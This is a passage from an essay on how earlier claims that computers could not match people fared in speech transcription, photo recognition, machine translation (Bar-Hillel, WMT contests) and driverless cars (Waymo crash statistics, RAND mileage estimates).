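| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's lead over people on Switchboard is about 21 words in a test of 21,400. That is too small to mean much, especially as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that the only correct transcript of a conversation is the one people write. The gap between IBM's system and people on CallHome is about 750 words, which is harder to dismiss. IBM traced much of the disagreement over human performance on CallHome to words Microsoft's transcribers had left out. It also found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data.

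Microsoft measured professionals doing ordinary work, while IBM measured professionals taking great care. Ordinary professional work is a fair standard for a skilled human, and by that standard computers matched humans at speech recognition in 2016. By IBM's standard the date is later, at least for casual conversation.

Pierce was right that sound alone would not be enough. Speech systems of this period looked, roughly, for the words w that made P(w) × P(a | w) as large as possible. P(a | w) is the probability that someone saying those words would produce the recorded sound a, and P(w) is the probability that anyone would say those words. P(w) stands in for the knowledge of the language that helps a native speaker on the noisy train. Microsoft estimated it from 145 million short word sequences and from neural networks trained on transcripts and other text. This gave the machine some of the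 knowledge of language that Pierce had asked for, but nothing close to a native speaker's intelligence.

### Labeled data or faster processors?

The basic ideas were decades old by 2012. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, and Yann LeCun had used them to read checks. Xiong and colleagues wrote that the basic structures of their speech networks had been known for a long time. Large labeled datasets came later, as did graphics processors, chips that suited the repetitive arithmetic of a network because they perform many simple calculations at once.

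Results from the ImageNet contest suggest that labeled pictures helped but were not enough on their own. Teams had more than a million of them in 2010 and 2011, yet the winning error fell only from 28.2% to 25.8%. AlexNet then cut the error to 16.4%, and adding extra ImageNet pictures to its training data lowered it only to 15.3%.

Epoch AI, a research group, studied about a hundred vision models and attributed roughly 45% of progress on ImageNet to more computing power, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Most of the algorithmic gains came from making better use of computing power. The 10% figure understates the value of data because it measures the benefit of adding pictures to an already large collection. A network with millions of weights would have had little chance of learning 1,000 categories from a few thousand pictures.

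The evidence from speech recognition is similar. Researchers collected the main telephone recordings in the 1990s and early 2000s, but according to Saon and colleagues the error rate on Switchboard was still 14% a few years before 2017. It then fell to 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8%. IBM trained its system on about 2,000 hours of speech, nearly all from those older collections. Large datasets were probably necessary for recognising both speech and pictures, but the timing depended more on when researchers had the processors to train the networks. This counts against the popular claim that datasets set the pace of AI in general. The four features also leave out computing power, which mattered in Go too.

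### Recognition in 2026

Naming the main object in a clear photograph is no longer a hard test for AI. The ImageNet organizers ended the classification contest after 2017, when the winning entry had an error rate of 2.25%. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), researchers have since moved on to testing whether models can reason about images. Recognition in a moving car is harder because the car has to act on the result immediately. According to *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), current models show little difficulty with CAPTCHAs made of text or photographs. In *MCA-Bench* (2025), models scored above 96% on simple puzzles but as low as 2.5% on those that required interaction or several steps of reasoning, which are different skills from recognition.

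Speech recognition still fails in more obvious ways. Harrington and colleagues put the error rate of the best systems at about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech, compared with 20–30% for the best systems of 2005. They also tested a leading open system on recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, each talking with a partner in a quiet room and wearing his own microphone. The test used five minutes of each man's speech, with no one else's included. Errors made up about 10% of the resulting text. Most of the substituted words changed the meaning, as when "music or radio" became "music already". The system also produced text for 57 of the 69 stretches of speech that the researchers could not make out.

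Accents remain a problem for speech recognition. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested call-center conversations in fourteen English accents and found large gaps between the best- and worst-recognised accents, even for systems with good averages. Meetings are harder still. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), seven systems had error rates of about 30% to 50% on recordings with several speakers, mostly because they left words out.

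Single words spoken without context are a modern equivalent of Pierce's noisy train. Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026), in *CARB*, tested eight systems on recordings by people from 50 countries and found higher error rates on short answers and heavy accents. Giving a system the question the speaker was answering can help it choose between similar-sounding words, but it can also lead the system to "correct" what the person said. If someone answers "spices" when the right answer is "species", the system may transcribe "species", and the person may get credit for a wrong answer.

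### Task record

The record below is for naming objects in photographs. Elson and colleagues made a "not now" claim about cats and dogs only. The date of first demonstration is approximate and refers to Caltech 101, an early standard test with 101 kinds of object. By 2017 Facebook was using convolutional networks to tag people's photographs.

Data availability rates 1 in 2007 because general collections held only tens of thousands of usable pictures. Asirra had three million, but only of cats and dogs. Simulability rates 0 because no program could produce realistic new photographs of a thousand kinds of object, although a generous judge might give 1 for computer graphics. Evaluation clarity rates 1 because each picture has a single official label even when it shows several objects, so a sensible answer can be marked wrong.

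| | Naming objects in photographs |
|---|---|
| Claim | Elson and colleagues, 2007: not without a major advance in machine vision |
| First demonstration | about 2004 |
| Skilled-human level | 2015 |
| Ordinary service | by 2017 |
| Data availability | 1, then 2 |
| Simulability | 0, then 0 |
| Evaluation clarity | 1, then 1 |
| Embodiment | 1, then 1 |

Speech also rates 1 for embodiment. Computers matched ordinary professional transcribers only about a year after they succeeded with photographs, but that was 47 years after Pierce's letter, while the success with photographs came eight years after Asirra.

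## Translation

In 1960 the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that computers would never match a good human translator, because translators rely on what they know about the world. Pierce made much the same argument about speech nine years later, when he said that a machine would need a native speaker's knowledge to follow it. By 2025 AI systems matched professional translators in several widely spoken languages, and they had picked up much of the knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind.

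In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world working on machine translation more than half-time. By the end of 1958, he counted the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers in the field.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel made the argument in an appendix to that survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). The appendix describes a child called Little John who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or a playpen, anyone who reads English well takes it to mean a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work that out.

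His reason was that readers know how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen and does not fit in a writing pen, and neither the passage nor a dictionary mentions this. He then dealt with three ways a programmer might try to help the machine:

- **More context.** Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had argued that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel answered that this holds for an intelligent reader. A machine could store the whole book and still not know the size of a playpen.
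- **Word association.** A program might choose the French *plume*, a writing pen, whenever "inkstand" is nearby. That works for "The pen was in the inkstand" and fails for "The inkstand was in the pen."
- **Supplying the knowledge.** The machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know endlessly many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, and so on, by inference rather than memory. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

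Bar-Hillel's claim varied in strength. In the survey he said he had an almost complete demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". In the appendix he mostly limited the claim to the foreseeable future. In a passage about a group at MIT, he wrote that he did not believe machines that could not learn would ever consistently translate well. That version has held up, since every system that later matched professional translators was a learning system.

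He also thought partly automated translation would soon be practical and commercially viable, using computers already in existence or under construction. A machine would produce a draft, and a person, the post-editor, would choose among the alternatives it offered and fix the rest. He admitted that a whole scientific article might contain no sentence like the one about the pen. He was more worried about a program that always guessed the most likely word and so produced smooth text that was about 95% right, because readers would have few clues to which parts were wrong.

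### ALPAC

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, concluded that human translators were faster and more accurate than machines and cost about half as much. Its chairman was John Pierce, who later wrote the letter on speech. ALPAC saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the foreseeable future. It recommended spending on linguistics and on aids for human translators, which is roughly what Bar-Hillel had wanted. American funding for machine translation then nearly stopped, and stayed low for more than a decade.

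The lost money probably mattered less than people in the field tend to think. The methods that eventually worked needed millions of translated sentences in digital form, and computers that could process them. The field could have afforded the sentences even in 1960, but no computer of the time could have learned much from them. Bar-Hillel cites estimates of a quarter to half a cent a word for retyping Russian in machine-readable form. At those prices, retyping a million twenty-word Russian sentences and their English translations would have cost $100,000 to $200,000, when the field was spending about $3 million a year.

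### Learning from parallel texts

Around 1990 a group at IBM that had worked on speech recognition applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence f in place of the recorded sound and an English sentence e in place of the spoken words. The program picks the e with the highest P(e) × P(f | e). It estimates P(e) from ordinary English text. To estimate P(f | e), the probability that e would appear in French as f, it needs the same text in both languages, and IBM used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament.

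A program can learn a dictionary from such texts without being told which words match. Suppose it has only two pairs of phrases: "the house" with *la maison*, and "the flower" with *la fleur*. It starts by treating all three French words as equally likely translations of each English word, at 33% each. It then divides each French word among the English words opposite it, in proportion to the current probabilities, and uses these shares to recalculate the probabilities. *La* appears opposite "the" twice and the other two French words once each, so the probability of *la* for "the" rises to 50%. After another round it is 60%, and the probability of *maison* for "house" has risen from 33% to 57%. With millions of sentences, the correct pairings end up with the highest probabilities.

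Statistical translation did not solve Bar-Hillel's problem. These programs had no information about the size of a toy box, and on his sentence they would normally choose the more common sense of "pen", the kind of decision by frequency he had warned against. They succeeded because many readers only wanted the gist. Google's free translation service started with statistical methods in 2006, and within ten years more than 500 million people were using it.

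In 2016 Google moved to a neural network that turns the whole source sentence into numbers and writes the translation one word at a time, giving more weight to whichever source words matter most at that point. Google's raters found about 60% fewer errors than in the old system, though the test used fairly simple sentences without context. But the network still learned from parallel texts, which contain little about the sizes of things. In 2021 Denis Emelin and Rico Sennrich tested translation networks on sentences very like Bar-Hillel's. To translate "The trophy does not fit into the suitcase because it is too big" into German, a translator has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, because the two German nouns differ in gender and take different pronouns. The networks did badly because they missed the clue that shows which noun is meant.

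Large language models, which are trained on general text and then to follow instructions, picked up the missing knowledge as a by-product. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered 87.5% of a large set of English puzzles like the trophy one, compared with about 94% for people. Bar-Hillel's own sentence is now a poor test because so many textbooks print it with the answer.

The universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought impossible turned out to be possible, without anyone having to write it down fact by fact. He was right that good translation requires such knowledge, but he assumed that a person would have to supply it. Models learned about playpens largely by predicting words from the words around them. Weaver's idea of using surrounding words was therefore better than Bar-Hillel allowed, although the models learned from vastly more text than the book being translated.

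Parallel texts are no longer central to building translation systems. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cohere built a translation model in five training steps, of which only the first used translations by people. Later, the model drafted a translation, a second model marked the errors, and a third repaired them, for up to ten rounds. Cohere then trained the first model to prefer the repaired version to its own draft. The first model already translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so the team had to search for difficult ones.

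### The parity dispute

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated news articles from Chinese into English as well as professional translators did, two years after it made a similar claim about speech recognition. Bilingual raters scored the sentences one at a time and gave the system and the professionals about the same marks.

Unlike the speech dispute, which was about how careful the human transcribers were, this one was about the judges and how much of the text they saw. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed professional translators the machine and human versions side by side. The translators had no clear preference when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human versions when they judged whole articles. This makes sense because a translation can call the same company by different names in successive sentences, each of which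 looks fine alone.

Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be plainer than original writing, and so easier to translate again. Without those sentences, raters ranked the human translations above the machine's, and professional translators saw a wider gap than other raters did.

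By 2018, a machine could match people on separate sentences of news, but not on whole articles. The whole-article test is the fairer test of Bar-Hillel's claim, which was about the word "pen" in a paragraph and about translation as experienced translators do it.

### What the yearly contests show

Researchers compare translation systems every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose main contest now follows the critics' advice. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), every test text was originally written in the language being translated from, and the systems received whole documents. Professional annotators marked the errors and scored each passage from 0 to 100. For three kinds of text, including news, the organisers picked documents that a program had predicted would be hard to translate.

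In 2024, language models did best in most of the eleven language pairs that people judged. The 2025 contest tested 60 systems, and people judged sixteen pairs. In fifteen of these, the annotators also scored a professional translation the same way as the machine entries. The best machine translation beat the professional one in nine pairs, tied in one (English to Korean) and lost in five. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system overall.

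These professional translations were probably not the best available. Kocmi and colleagues note that they did not necessarily get the editing that a legal document or a published novel would. But Bar-Hillel said he was comparing only averages, and his standard was the average qualified translator, mistakes included, so the 2025 results meet his standard.

A researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 of the English–Serbian documents and found that the annotators had failed to flag nonexistent words and had marked correct passages as errors. Gemini still came out ahead of the human translation in the recheck.

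Automatic scores did much worse. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair but one, partly, it seems, because its training had rewarded it for scoring well on similar programs. It ranked first for English into Egyptian Arabic, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and such scoring programs usually aren't told which language to expect.

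That is a reason to be careful with 2026 scores from AI judges. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere report 84.4 for the best version of their model and 68.2 for Google Translate on the 2026 WMT test set, but the AI judge that gave these scores uses the same scoring method that filtered the model's training data.

For 2026, WMT (2026) also encouraged its human translators to correct a machine's draft instead of starting from scratch, and it planned no human version at all for many language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports rankings from an AI judge called FACET. Translations that people made by correcting a machine's draft ranked first or second in every language pair they were entered in, with an average rank of 1.3, while those written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. Bar-Hillel had recommended this partnership of machine and post-editor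 66 years earlier. FACET may have scored the corrected translations higher because they were more polished than first drafts, or it may unfairly penalize translations that depart from the wording of the original.

### The same task in different languages

Translation offers a test that no other case does. Translating an article into Icelandic is the same job as translating it into Chinese, and the same program can attempt both. What differs most is how much text exists to learn from. These are human annotators' scores from the 2025 contest, for translation out of English:

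| Into | Professional | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 85.6 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 79.6 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.3 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 83.2 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.7 |

The professional translator beat every machine in Estonian, which has about a million speakers, and in Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million. The same Claude model scored 86.9 in Chinese and 47.8 in Icelandic. Among the nine cases, this comparison is about the closest to a controlled experiment on data, and it supports data availability as a predictor.

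There are exceptions in both directions. Japanese has an enormous amount of text, yet the professional won there and in Japanese to Chinese. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal with tens of millions of speakers but little formal writing, should have come out like Icelandic, but Gemini beat the professional. Its closeness to Hindi may explain that, though this explanation is after the fact. The results also depend on which translators the organisers hired. The professional Russian translation scored only 70.5, so Gemini's 13-point lead there may be partly due to a weak human translation.

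The Maasai row supports few conclusions, because even the professional translation scored below 10 and the systems often wrote Swahili, an unrelated language that many Maasai people also speak. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine output largely unusable.

The three-step data scale misses most of this. Icelandic has a few million sentences paired with English and scores 2, the same as Chinese, which has vastly more. Maasai scores 1, since a Bible alone supplies about 31,000 matched verses. The scale separates Maasai from the rest but cannot explain why Icelandic lags behind Chinese.

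For the smallest languages, some teams have returned to the kind of tools Bar-Hillel's colleagues used. The 2026 contest added Northern Sámi and two small languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. According to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, one entry for Northern Sámi combined existing dictionaries with translated grammar rules, and another team gave a language model explicit linguistic knowledge.

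### Fiction and specialist texts

In the 2025 contest, literary texts were the easiest for machines to translate. Speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. The literary result is weaker evidence about literature than it sounds, because the English text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction website and the annotators were looking mainly for errors.

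The Serbian recheck came closer to judging style, because the researcher also marked passages that read as natural Serbian while keeping the full meaning. About 4% of the words in the human translation fell in such passages, against about 3.5% for Gemini and 1% or less for most of the other systems. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the rankings, scored highest at nearly 6%, but almost 10% of its words were in passages with errors. On this small sample, the best machines wrote nearly as idiomatically as a working professional, but they were not compared with a top literary translator.

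Specialist writing is also difficult because a translator has to use exactly the right term every time. The organisers of a separate contest on technical terms (WMT, 2025) described machine translation of general text as nearly human, at least for languages with plenty of data, but thought that translation in science, finance and law was still far from solved.

### Task record

By a cautious estimate, machines reached skilled-human level in 2025 for general text between languages with plenty of data. They may have reached it a year or two earlier in the easiest languages. If translating single sentences is enough, the date is 2018. Either date puts translation after chess, Go, photographs and speech. The 2025 results for Icelandic and Estonian do not meet the skilled-human standard.

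Machine translation came into ordinary use long before it matched skilled human translators, unlike the other cases so far, because a rough translation is often better than none. It was first demonstrated in 1954, in a public trial where Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate several dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences.

Data availability was 0 in 1960 because existing translations were on paper. Evaluation clarity was also 0 because checking a system required qualified people to compare its output with a human translation. By 2024, evaluation clarity was 1 because automatic scores were useful but sometimes badly wrong, as they were for Egyptian Arabic. Simulability rose from 0 to 1 because models can now train on each other's corrections. But AI judges are a flawed substitute for readers. At Cohere, the training step that relied most directly on an AI judge's scores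 made translations into some less common languages worse.

| | Translation |
|---|---|
| Claim | Bar-Hillel, 1960: no imaginable program could do it at high quality without human help |
| First demonstration | 1954 |
| Skilled-human level | 2025 (2018 for single sentences) |
| Ordinary service | about 2006, at lower quality |
| Data availability | 0, then 2 |
| Simulability | 0, then 1 |
| Evaluation clarity | 0, then 1 |
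| Embodiment | 0, then 0 |

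## Driving

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a skill computers could not easily take over. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, now provides about 1.5 million driverless rides a month in California alone. As with translation, computers learned from recordings the knowledge that nobody could write down. But driving errors are more likely to kill people than translation errors, and it took much longer to show that a driverless car was safe than to show that it could drive.

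### The left turn

In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) asked which tasks people would still do better than computers. Their second chapter describes a truck driver taking in a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations. They wrote that a programmer could capture much of this with cameras and other sensors. But a driver turning left across oncoming traffic must consider so many things that they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a computer would need.

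The argument came from a 2003 paper they wrote with David Autor, which divided work into routine tasks, whose steps people can spell out, and nonroutine tasks. According to *RoboTruckers*, a book chapter on automation in trucking, the paper quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi as saying that no amount of schooling in the theory of the car can replace a driver's skill.

Levy and Murnane said that putting such knowledge into software was "at present" enormously difficult, and they wrote in their first chapter that the boundary between human and computer work moves as computer scientists extend what computers can do. Their claim was about the present, but later writers made it stronger. Frey and Osborne wrote in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that Levy and Murnane had asserted that driving in traffic was "insusceptible to automation". Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in a book excerpt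 reprinted in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), wrote that Levy and Murnane had called it "not automatable". Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess was also made stronger in later retellings.

The evidence in 2004 supported the economists' view. That March DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over a 150-mile route through the Mojave Desert, with no traffic. According to WBUR's excerpt, the best entrant took hours to cover less than eight miles. In the second race, in October 2005, five vehicles finished a course of about 130 miles. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town, where six vehicles finished among other moving cars.

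### From rules to recordings

Stanley, the Stanford car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, already showed what was wrong with the argument, because nobody had to define safe ground for it. A person drove it across the desert, and its software treated the ground the driver chose as safe and adjusted its estimates to match.

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, then started Google's project. Maximus and Me's *Burkhard Bilder's brilliant New Yorker essay on driverless cars* (2013) quotes an account of how Thrun hired the leading engineers from the DARPA races. The engineers soon found that the official rules of the road were not enough. Most drivers don't wait their turn at a four-way stop, so a car that does can wait a long time. *RoboTruckers* notes that some driverless cars have had accidents because they followed rules such as the posted speed limit too strictly.

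In October 2010 Google announced that its modified Toyota Priuses had driven more than 1,000 miles with no human involvement and more than 140,000 with occasional help. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that the challenge "has largely been met". Every car had a person behind the wheel, and the first public rides with no one there came ten years later.

Computers learned the driving skills that people find hardest to describe mostly from examples. Engineers wrote some rules, including traffic laws and limits on how close the car may come to other things. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down everything a driver knows, but they wrongly assumed that a computer needed it written down.

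### How a driverless car turns left

Many times a second, a driverless car senses what is around it, predicts what everything will do next, and plans its path.

Google's early cars used lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. According to Popular Science's *Google's Self-Driving Cars*, a unit on the roof swept 64 beams around the car and took more than a million measurements a second, mapping the surroundings to within about 11 centimeters. Radar added the speeds of objects, and cameras added their colors. A map made in advance showed fixed objects such as crosswalks and telephone poles, so the software could focus on whatever moved. Neural networks like those that label photographs then identified each moving object as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian.

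Another network predicts where each moving thing will go by estimating several possible paths and the probability of each. Recorded miles matter most for this step. The training program gives the network the first few seconds of a recorded scene and compares its prediction with the rest of the recording. The recording contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the scene or explain why another driver slowed down.

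**Planning.** The planner considers many possible paths for the car and chooses one that makes progress without much risk. In an example with invented numbers, the car needs four seconds to turn left across the opposite lane. An oncoming car is 75 meters away, traveling at 15 meters a second (about 34 miles an hour). The network predicts a 90% chance that its driver will hold that speed and arrive in five seconds, which leaves time to turn. It predicts an 8% chance that the driver will slow down, and a 2% chance that the driver will speed up to catch a yellow light, average 20 meters a second and arrive in 3.75 seconds. Turning now carries about a 2% risk of a crash. A driver who took that risk ten times a day would crash about once every five days, so the planner makes the car wait.

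If the car's predictions of what other people will do are vague, its planner waits too long. Brad Ideas' *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* describes residents of Chandler, Arizona, who were tired of Waymo's early vans hesitating at one left turn near the company's offices. Some said they hated the vans. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, thought predicting other people was the hardest part of driving. He also made one of the better forecasts about driving. The Eponymous Pickle's *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017) quotes his estimate that safe left turns would take five to ten years to perfect, which meant 2022 to 2027.

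Simulation lets engineers reuse the recorded miles. They can replay a scene with new software, or change it so that the oncoming car is faster or a pedestrian steps out. They can also rebuild real accidents, and Waymo (2023) cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes and its collision-avoidance tests. But the simulator has to include people, who are only as realistic as its model of how people behave. If the other cars just repeat what they did in the recording, they won't react when the driverless car does something new. Unlike in Go, where the simulated game is the real game, practice in simulated driving depends on the same predictions of behavior that it is meant to improve.

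### Why the verdict took so long

People are better drivers than accident statistics make them seem. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the American rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Test fleets record very few of the situations that kill people, and engineers cannot easily simulate situations they have not thought of.

In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The car's safety driver was not watching the road.

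In 2016 two RAND researchers, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles a fleet would need to prove itself by driving alone. Their simplest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, with a death rate r of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as people, that chance has to fall to 5%:

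- e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 3.0
- n = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

Human drivers would be expected to cause three deaths over about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In 2016 no developer had logged much more than 1.3 million miles.

Showing that a fleet is safer than people takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, people would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. A count of 44 typically varies by about 7 through luck alone, so a gap of 11 is only just big enough to rule out luck at the 95% level.

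*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that calculations of this second kind assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate when deaths are few, and proposes a method for fleets with ten or fewer fatal crashes. The 275-million-mile figure does not depend on a bell curve. In December 2025, a safety engineer argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for the field, that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. A developer has already tested the car in many other ways, so the useful question is how much each mile adds to existing confidence in it.

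That is fair, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need evidence besides test driving. But their method also overstates how much test miles can show, because it counts every mile as evidence about the same driver even though companies keep changing their software.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same calculation, driverless cars would have to drive about 4 million miles without an injury to show that their injury rate is no higher than that. The test for ordinary crashes takes fewer miles. Claims about the safety of driverless cars have so far depended mainly on injuries and crashes.

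### Waymo's crash record

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with people driving in the same areas and years. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because people don't report every minor crash. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

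That amounts to 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 200. The gap is too large to be luck, though luck could explain some of the differences between cities. According to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, the crash rate was lower than for human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

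*Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) summarizes a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers of 56 million driverless miles. The study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, where cars make left turns. By June 2026 the fleet had driven 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies roughly 3 such crashes instead of 58.

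Results for a single city can still mislead because the samples are small. According to Waymo (2026), its cars were in no serious crashes in Atlanta, while a typical driver covering the same miles would have been in about 1.2. A typical driver would also have had none about 30% of the time by luck.

At more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but it has not met Kalra and Paddock's test, which allows no deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other vehicles died. Nobody would blame the Waymo for that, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes involving blameless drivers. On deaths alone, the comparison remains unsettled. At its present mileage, the fleet would take about 24 years to reach 5 billion miles.

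The comparisons have other weaknesses. The human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating the average is easier than beating a careful driver. Waymo drove on no freeways during the IIHS study, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, and freeways account for 22% of people's police-reported crashes. Its cars were also often empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This makes the injury comparisons somewhat too favorable to Waymo but doesn't affect crash counts.

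### Where the cars can drive

In October 2020, Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix. The service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

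Waymo's service is large but still limited to certain places. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists service areas of about 350 square miles in Phoenix and about 50 in Houston, Dallas and Tampa. The cars depend on maps that Waymo makes in advance, which analysts regard as a limit on what the crash data can prove (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July.

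Weather also limits the evidence. Waymo's published mileage to June 2026 comes from Los Angeles, the San Francisco area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, none of which gets much snow. In September, Waymo opened in Denver, where snow is common. Because almost all of the published miles were on clear roads, they can't show how the cars will compare with human drivers on ice.

Staff in an office remotely assist a car when it cannot work out what to do. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California between July and September 2026, about four for every hundred rides, or one every 206 miles. The rate per mile had not improved since the previous quarter. Waymo says its staff advise the car and do not steer it. If so, the service passes the test of having no hidden person doing the work, but the cars are not fully independent.

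### Promises of an early arrival

People who built or financed driverless cars made much less accurate forecasts than Pratt. In 2013 Morgan Stanley forecast that cars would have "complete autonomous capability" between 2018 and 2022 and that the market would be fully autonomous by 2026, according to The New York Review of Books. In September 2026 Waymo had at least 3,800 robotaxis in the United States, which has roughly 260 million cars.

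Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In July 2026 Tesla was still testing driverless vehicles. According to the economic policy newsletter Faster, Please!, Andrew Yang made a similar prediction in 2018 while running for US president, saying that a million truck drivers would be out of work within a few years.

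Some experts were more careful. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars and promised to score them every year. He expected, for example, that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. Brooks (2021) reported that almost nothing had changed over the previous year.

Impressive early demonstrations probably misled the optimists. They made full autonomy seem both inevitable and imminent, according to a 2026 retrospective from Gies College of Business. A car that handles 99% of trips perfectly looks nearly finished, but the other 1% can take longer to solve than everything before it. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 calculation also showed that proving even a perfect car safe would take a long time.

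### Task record

The first demonstration was DARPA's 2007 contest, the first in which driverless cars had to deal with other traffic. The date they reached skilled-human level is harder to choose. Waymo finished its first million driverless miles in early 2023 with two crashes of the kind people report to the police. At the rate IIHS used, human drivers would have had about four over that distance, and they would do as well as Waymo by luck about 23% of the time. Over three million miles, Waymo would have had about four crashes at its usual rate, compared with twelve for human drivers, who would do as well as Waymo by luck less than 1% of the time. Waymo passed three million miles later in 2023.

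The evidence was therefore good enough in 2023, for city streets in mapped areas. The cars may have been as safe as human drivers when public rides began in 2020, but nobody could have known that then. A judge who also required driving on freeways or in snow, or enough evidence to compare deaths, would say that computers had not yet mastered driving.

Data availability rose from 0 in 2004, when hardly anyone had recorded driving with the sensors a driverless car uses, to 2 by 2022. Simulability rose from 0 to 1 because realistic simulated traffic is built from recorded traffic. Evaluation clarity rose from 0 in 2004 to 1 in 2022, when ordinary crashes could be used for an early assessment, though it would still be 0 if based on deaths alone.

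| | Driving |
|---|---|
| Claim | Levy and Murnane, 2004: hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn across traffic |
| First demonstration | 2007 |
| Skilled-human level | 2023 (city streets in mapped areas) |
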